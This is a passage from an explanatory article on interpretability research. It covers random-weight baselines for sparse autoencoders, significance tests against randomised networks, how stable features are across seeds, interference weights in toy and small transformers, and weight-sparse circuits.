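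The test with equally common features is stronger evidence because differences in frequency can't explain the failure to recover them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

However, both tests pack many features into few dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features shift the measured activation of an inactive one by about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then look at least as active as a truly active feature with a strength of 1. The TopK autoencoder succeeds despite this interference, but the others may fail less severely in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

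### Random directions and random detectors

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines that keep part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values:

- The *frozen decoder* has random feature directions that never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but training may move each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.
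- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. Training adjusts the directions and the threshold above which each feature is active.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, most of one JumpReLU autoencoder's directions had hardly moved, but it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end.

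The researchers measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features and predict from each description which of 100 passages activated the feature. For *probing*, they selected the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and used it to classify texts. For *causal editing*, they took a sentence about Paris and replaced some of its feature activations with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

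The best-known figures from the paper are 0.87 for a baseline against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
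| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. No single baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure.

### What the baselines still learn

How damaging these results are depends on how random the baselines are. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so this baseline's good probing score doesn't show that random features are enough. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for these two measures, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.638, and only about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained autoencoder's features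 averaged 0.90.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn directions that partly match real features. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can be 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out a close match but does not rule out a substantial partial one.

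They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with any new direction. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681. This is better evidence for their view that directions can stay close to random with little effect on the measures.

Editing scores should be compared with the score for an edit that changes nothing, which would be about 0.5 because the edit would fail to alter the chosen fact but preserve all the others. One frozen decoder for Llama collapsed in training, explained none of the variance and was no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. Because the trained autoencoder scored only slightly higher than a collapsed one in that layer, a small gap between it and a baseline there means little. In layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder's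 0.728 is well above 0.5, but the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly above it.

With three random seeds per version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so the claim that the baselines "match" them is too broad. But many of the differences were small, and a researcher who saw a probing score of 0.69 without a baseline could easily have taken it as proof of successful learning.

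### False positives among thousands of features

The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Suppose a researcher searches the 73,728 features in a Gemma autoencoder for one that detects positive film reviews. The test set has 100 reviews, 50 of them positive, and each feature is active on a random half of the set. At a significance level of 0.05, about 3,700 features will pass by chance. About three will classify at least 70 reviews correctly, although a feature chosen in advance would do so only about 4 times in 100,000.

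The researcher can correct for this by dividing the significance level by the number of features, which lowers it to about 0.0000007. Another remedy is to choose a feature using the first 100 reviews and test it on another 100, where it will probably classify about 50 correctly.

Neither remedy removes a feature that happens to respond to a useful word. If a random encoder contains a feature that is active on "masterpiece", that feature will help recognise positive reviews in any sample. The correlation is real, but it comes from how people write reviews, so it can appear even if the language model has learned nothing about sentiment. To detect this, the researcher has to compare the result with a random network.

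### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reported the randomly weighted copy of BERT that seemed to track the sentiment of film reviews, turns this comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

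If two of 20 randomised copies do as well as the trained network, p is (2 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.14. The researcher can randomise all the weights, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels, depending on what the test should rule out.

The paper applied the test to probes for three properties. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences and 20 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on BERT's middle layers passed the test. For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept the embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised the rest, and found that the final layers of the trained model add to what the embeddings contain.

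With 20 random copies, the test can easily miss a real difference, because a single copy that does as well as the trained model raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers.

Testing each feature of a large autoencoder this way would be impractical, because reaching the corrected significance level of 0.0000007 would require about 1.5 million random copies. It is easier to find the best feature for a concept in the trained network, use the same search to find the best one in each random copy, and compare only those. Each random copy then has as many chances of a lucky match as the trained network.

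### Several sets of features for the same activations

Beating a random baseline is only a minimal test, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper argues that, more fundamentally, the data in many interpretability problems do not determine a unique answer. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. The researcher chooses which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The problem is *identifiable* if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error.

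If a network can complete a task by either of two parallel routes, an explanation that contains only one of them, whichever it is, reproduces the network's behaviour. More data won't help the researcher choose between the two explanations unless the researcher also asks different questions, such as what happens when one route is blocked.

Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. In the two-dimensional example, the true directions and the diagonal ones rebuild the activations equally well. The sparsity penalty favours the true directions, because rebuilding (1, 0) takes a total activation of 1 with them and about 1.4 with the diagonals. But the researcher chose the penalty, so the answer is unique only if the network stores its features the way the penalty favours.

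If a model had a single correct set of features, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three language models. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with ReLU units and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones at the same level of sparsity. TopK was the best at recovering features planted in artificial data, but Korznikov and colleagues found that this advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one.

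Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a set of features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Features that don't recur across autoencoders could be real, since each autoencoder might find a different part of a longer list, or they could be accidents of training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder trained separately. Stable features, those likely to reappear, accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling.

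Groups of unstable features lay in regions of the activation space that recurred across seeds, so these features were not pure noise. In two dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another learns the diagonals. No single feature recurs, because the highest similarity between the two sets is only 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between seeds is like this. They also built more stable autoencoders by pooling distinct features from several seeds, and these explained as much of the variance.

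*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that good performance does not ensure stability. Even a stable feature, which recurs when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed, may not be something the language model learned. In a random transformer, the word "trainers" always has the same embedding, so a feature for it would probably recur with every seed. Testing the language model means randomising its weights, because changing the seed tests only the autoencoder.

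### Whether the features are meaningless

When a random baseline scores nearly as well as a trained autoencoder, the score is poor evidence of learning, though the features may still be meaningful. Suppose 90 per cent of the features a model has learned get a high score, as do 88 per cent of features that only reflect the text. If the two kinds are equally common, a high score raises the probability that a feature is learned from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.88)).

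A high score for a feature of a random network may be correct, because a description such as "the word *tasks*" may be accurate. But an accurate description doesn't show that training created the feature.

Heap and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their paper that autoencoders offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the current version, they claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found complex, learned features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not arguing against using them.

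One defence of autoencoders is that their features may be meaningful in groups even if single directions are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and change features one at a time, so autoencoders would lose their main uses if single features weren't meaningful. They also tested probes with five features instead of one, and the best baselines were still only 3.0 to 7.9 per cent behind. This is a weak test of the defence, because five features are few for a shared region of the activation space. In layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK's lead over its best baseline grew from 4.0 to 6.0 per cent when the probe used five features. The recurring regions found by Gerasimov and colleagues support the defence more directly, though they also mean that researchers shouldn't attach much importance to one unstable feature.

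There can be good evidence for a particular feature even when an average score fails to distinguish sparse autoencoder features from random baselines. The Arabic-script feature, for example, had a close match in a second model, and removing it made Arabic text harder to predict. Neither finding depends on an automated score. The effect on prediction is especially useful because it has no real counterpart in a random transformer, which predicts text badly with or without the feature. This evidence would be stronger if removing features from a frozen-decoder baseline had a smaller or less specific effect.

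Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of autoencoder should train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap on each measure separately. The baseline should also fit the claim. A researcher who claims that a feature's activations pick out a concept needs to beat the frozen encoder, while one who claims that the feature's direction controls the output should compare it with the frozen decoder. Only a comparison with a language model that has random weights can test whether the model learned the feature in training.

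## Separating real connections between features from interference

Researchers visualise a feature partly through its connections. Feature displays list the output tokens that the feature promotes, and some diagrams draw a line from the feature to every other feature it strengthens or weakens. Even if a language model has learned all the features in such a diagram, many of the connections may be useless, because features with overlapping directions are connected whether or not the connection helps the model.

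### Three features in two dimensions

A small example of superposition has three features in two dimensions. Their directions have a length of 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by multiplying its direction by its activation and adding the result to the layer. It reads the feature by taking the dot product of the layer with the same direction. If only A is active, at 1, the layer contains (1, 0). Reading B then gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which is a false signal from A because B is absent from the input. The other pairs of directions also have a dot product of −0.5.

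| Active features | Readings of A, B and C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

The ReLU's threshold at zero removes the false signals in the first row. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active. When A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading. In the last row, B is present but weak, and the threshold sets its reading to zero. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

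Removing positive interference requires a higher threshold. When five features are arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature makes its two neighbours look active at 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes this interference but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* compensated by lengthening their directions, but real activations below 0.31 still disappear.

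Of the nine connections among A, B and C, the three that link a feature to itself have strength 1, and the other six have strength −0.5. The network only had to copy each feature, and the six negative connections exist because two dimensions have no room for three directions at right angles. A diagram of all nine connections would misleadingly suggest that the features suppress one another for a purpose.

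### A toy model of interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such connections in the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features x into fewer dimensions, and Wᵀ expands them again. The entries of U = WᵀW are the connections between features. Researchers call them *virtual weights* because the network stores only W. The first toy model compressed 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, into 20 dimensions. The 2,000 entries of W therefore produced 10,000 virtual weights, but the task needed only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

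Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of an *interference weight*. The first compares the virtual weights with the ideal ones that a network with enough room would have, and counts the difference as interference. The second removes one connection at a time:

ΔL = loss without the connection − loss with it

A connection is interference if ΔL is zero or negative, meaning that the network does no worse without it. In the three-feature network, the connection from A to B is interference. Removing it changes nothing when A is active alone, and corrects the reading of B from 0.5 to 1 when A and B are both active at 1.

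Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the toy model from different random starts. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared the output connections of matching features in two language models. The resemblance suggests that real models have interference weights too, though it doesn't show which weights they are.

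For the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, real and interference weights overlap in size, so researchers can't separate them just by ignoring small connections. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a second toy model, which had to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a random matrix A instead of copying its input. The model represented 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and measuring ΔL means running the model with each one removed. Olah and colleagues therefore tested scores that need less computation. One is *expected attribution*, a connection's average effect on its target over many inputs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 whenever it is active. Its connection to feature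 A is 0.8, and the two are active together on one token in a million. Its connection to feature B is 0.1, and the two are active together on one token in a thousand. The expected attributions are 0.000004 for A and 0.0005 for B, so the weaker connection ranks far higher.

None of the scores that take little compute did very well when judged by how many real connections they found. They looked much more promising when Olah and colleagues weighted each connection by its ΔL, since missing a connection that barely matters does little harm. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later tried a learned score on the same kind of toy model. According to the paper, keeping only the highest-scoring connections gave a lower loss than the complete model, as one would expect if the discarded connections were harmful.

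Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They think much more work with toy models is possible.

### Connections on a single prompt

Interference was the main reason the team at Anthropic turned to *attribution graphs*, which show how active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. If two features are never active together, the connection between them never appears in these graphs, however strong it is. This removes many misleading connections without anyone having to decide which ones are real.

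An attribution graph explains only one answer, though. A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves in general needs connections that hold for every prompt. The graph also includes interference between features that are active together. In the second row of the three-feature table, for example, it would show A and B suppressing each other.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for specific interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on English text and computer code. To get readable features, they used a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from its input. They then calculated all the connections among input tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and output tokens, including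 those that pass through attention. There were 331 million connections, more than a hundred for every parameter.

For example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The strongest connection from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because it adds up the contributions of the direct, attention and MLP paths. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token, but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

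Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. *Effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the output probabilities. For a connection of strength w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [ s² × p(1 − p) ]

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove the connection, which is ΔL again. A harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

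Suppose a connection has a strength of 1 and its source has an activation of 1. If the model gives the target token a probability of 20 per cent with the connection, removing the connection would lower that probability to 8.4 per cent.

| How often the token really comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.08 | −0.135 |
| 10% of the time | 0.08 | −0.035 |
| 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |

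Effectiveness is the same in every row because it ignores which token was correct. It is good at identifying strong connections that hardly matter. A connection of strength 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002, so it is 40,000 times less effective than the connection in the table despite being twice as strong.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is of this kind. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top group. "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case endings.

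Strength can be a good guide to which connections are helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese, the strongest connections promoted the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters. These connections were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness made little difference. High effectiveness also doesn't always mean that a connection is useful. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had strong connections to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list but left other harmful connections mixed in with the helpful ones.

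Effectiveness also has to account for connections that keep a feature switched off. One feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code, and its strongest negative connections came from spaces and other blank tokens. The attention step sends the feature similar signals on line breaks and on these other tokens, and the negative connections stop it from activating on the other tokens. A score that counts only moments when source and target are both active would leave out this effect. For connections to features, Turner and colleagues therefore recalculated whether the target would have been active without the connection.

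To compare the two measures, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 connections from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective connections had helpfulness close to zero, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Effectiveness can therefore identify connections that do nothing, but not harmful ones that have a small effect. Helpfulness can identify both, but this result doesn't independently test the measure, because Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful.

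Measuring a connection's helpfulness takes a lot of computing. Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the average settles only after a very large amount of text. A formula that needs little computing works for connections that lead directly to output tokens, but Turner and colleagues had enough computing power to measure only samples of the other connections, using a billion tokens.

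### Removing the least effective connections

Turner and colleagues then removed connections, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used for training. The complete model had a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms).

| Connections removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.070 means the model typically gives the correct token about 7 per cent less probability than before. Removing the weakest connections instead of the least effective ones did much more damage at every stage.

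Most of the connections are therefore dispensable, but the remaining 15 per cent still number about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. When the researchers kept only roughly as many connections as the transformer has parameters, performance became much worse.

A better score would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Many of these barely matter, and 2.43 per cent of the sample provided 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. Across all connections, that share would still leave about 8 million to interpret. Reaching 99 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 13.6 per cent of all connections, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing connections one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

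Turner and colleagues conclude that the choice of features is a bigger obstacle than interference. For example, the model may handle tokens in groups, such as tokens that end words and tokens that begin new ones. One connection between two groups of 100 tokens each would then look like 10,000 helpful connections between single tokens. Several of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably were too. These faults don't affect the "utions" example, which connects one token to another and involves no learned features.

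### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

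Limiting each unit to reading from and writing to a few channels should reduce interference, because two units are directly connected only if one writes to a channel that the other reads. If a model has 2,000 channels, and each unit writes to five and reads from five, chosen at random, about 99 per cent of pairs share no channel, so the connection between them is exactly zero. In an ordinary model with 256 channels, where every unit uses all of them, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.06, and almost no connection is exactly zero.

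Gao and colleagues compared the sizes of circuits in sparse and ordinary models, rather than measuring interference weights. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the *circuit*, the smallest part of each model that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in the ordinary ones. When they removed only the circuit from a model, performance on the task fell severely.

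The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quotation mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The circuit for nested lists was harder to isolate. Its main channels alone have 283 such connections.

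That second circuit also gave the best evidence that the researchers had understood part of the model. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

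Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same capability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and has simpler circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

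Their method of finding circuits can also add structure of its own. Jacob Drori tested it in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He largely reproduced the smaller circuits, then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy using about 30 nodes, while the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" used about 10. The nonsense task, which works much like a random baseline, shows that a small, accurate circuit may be partly a product of the search.

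In another test, Drori searched for circuits that chose between "him" and "her", using only sentences about one man and one woman. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the complete model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used a different rule from the model. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values, and he thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits. He stresses that his results are evidence against the search method, not against training sparse models.

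### Interference in large models

Nobody has yet measured interference weights in a large model the way Turner and colleagues did in their small one. The Anthropic team had noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, they had no further evidence. Such a connection might instead matter on text outside the sample, or it might be keeping the second feature off.

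Effectiveness and helpfulness are hard to apply at that scale. In a model with many layers, a connection between two features can affect the output through a huge number of later paths, and Turner and colleagues say their measures don't scale well except for direct effects on the output. It would be more practical to measure the loss for a small sample of connections in a real model and use the results to check the scores that take less computation, as Olah and colleagues suggest.

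Sparse training might also help researchers study ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer model. They only propose comparing bridged models to study interference weights.

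Researchers also don't know whether they can safely ignore interference weights once they have found them. Olah and colleagues think this is probably true for questions about a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced, and they mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. A connection's helpfulness is averaged over ordinary text, so a connection that changes the answer on one prompt in a billion would look irrelevant even if that prompt were dangerous. Researchers could check for such cases by searching for inputs on which the supposedly useless connections change what the model does.
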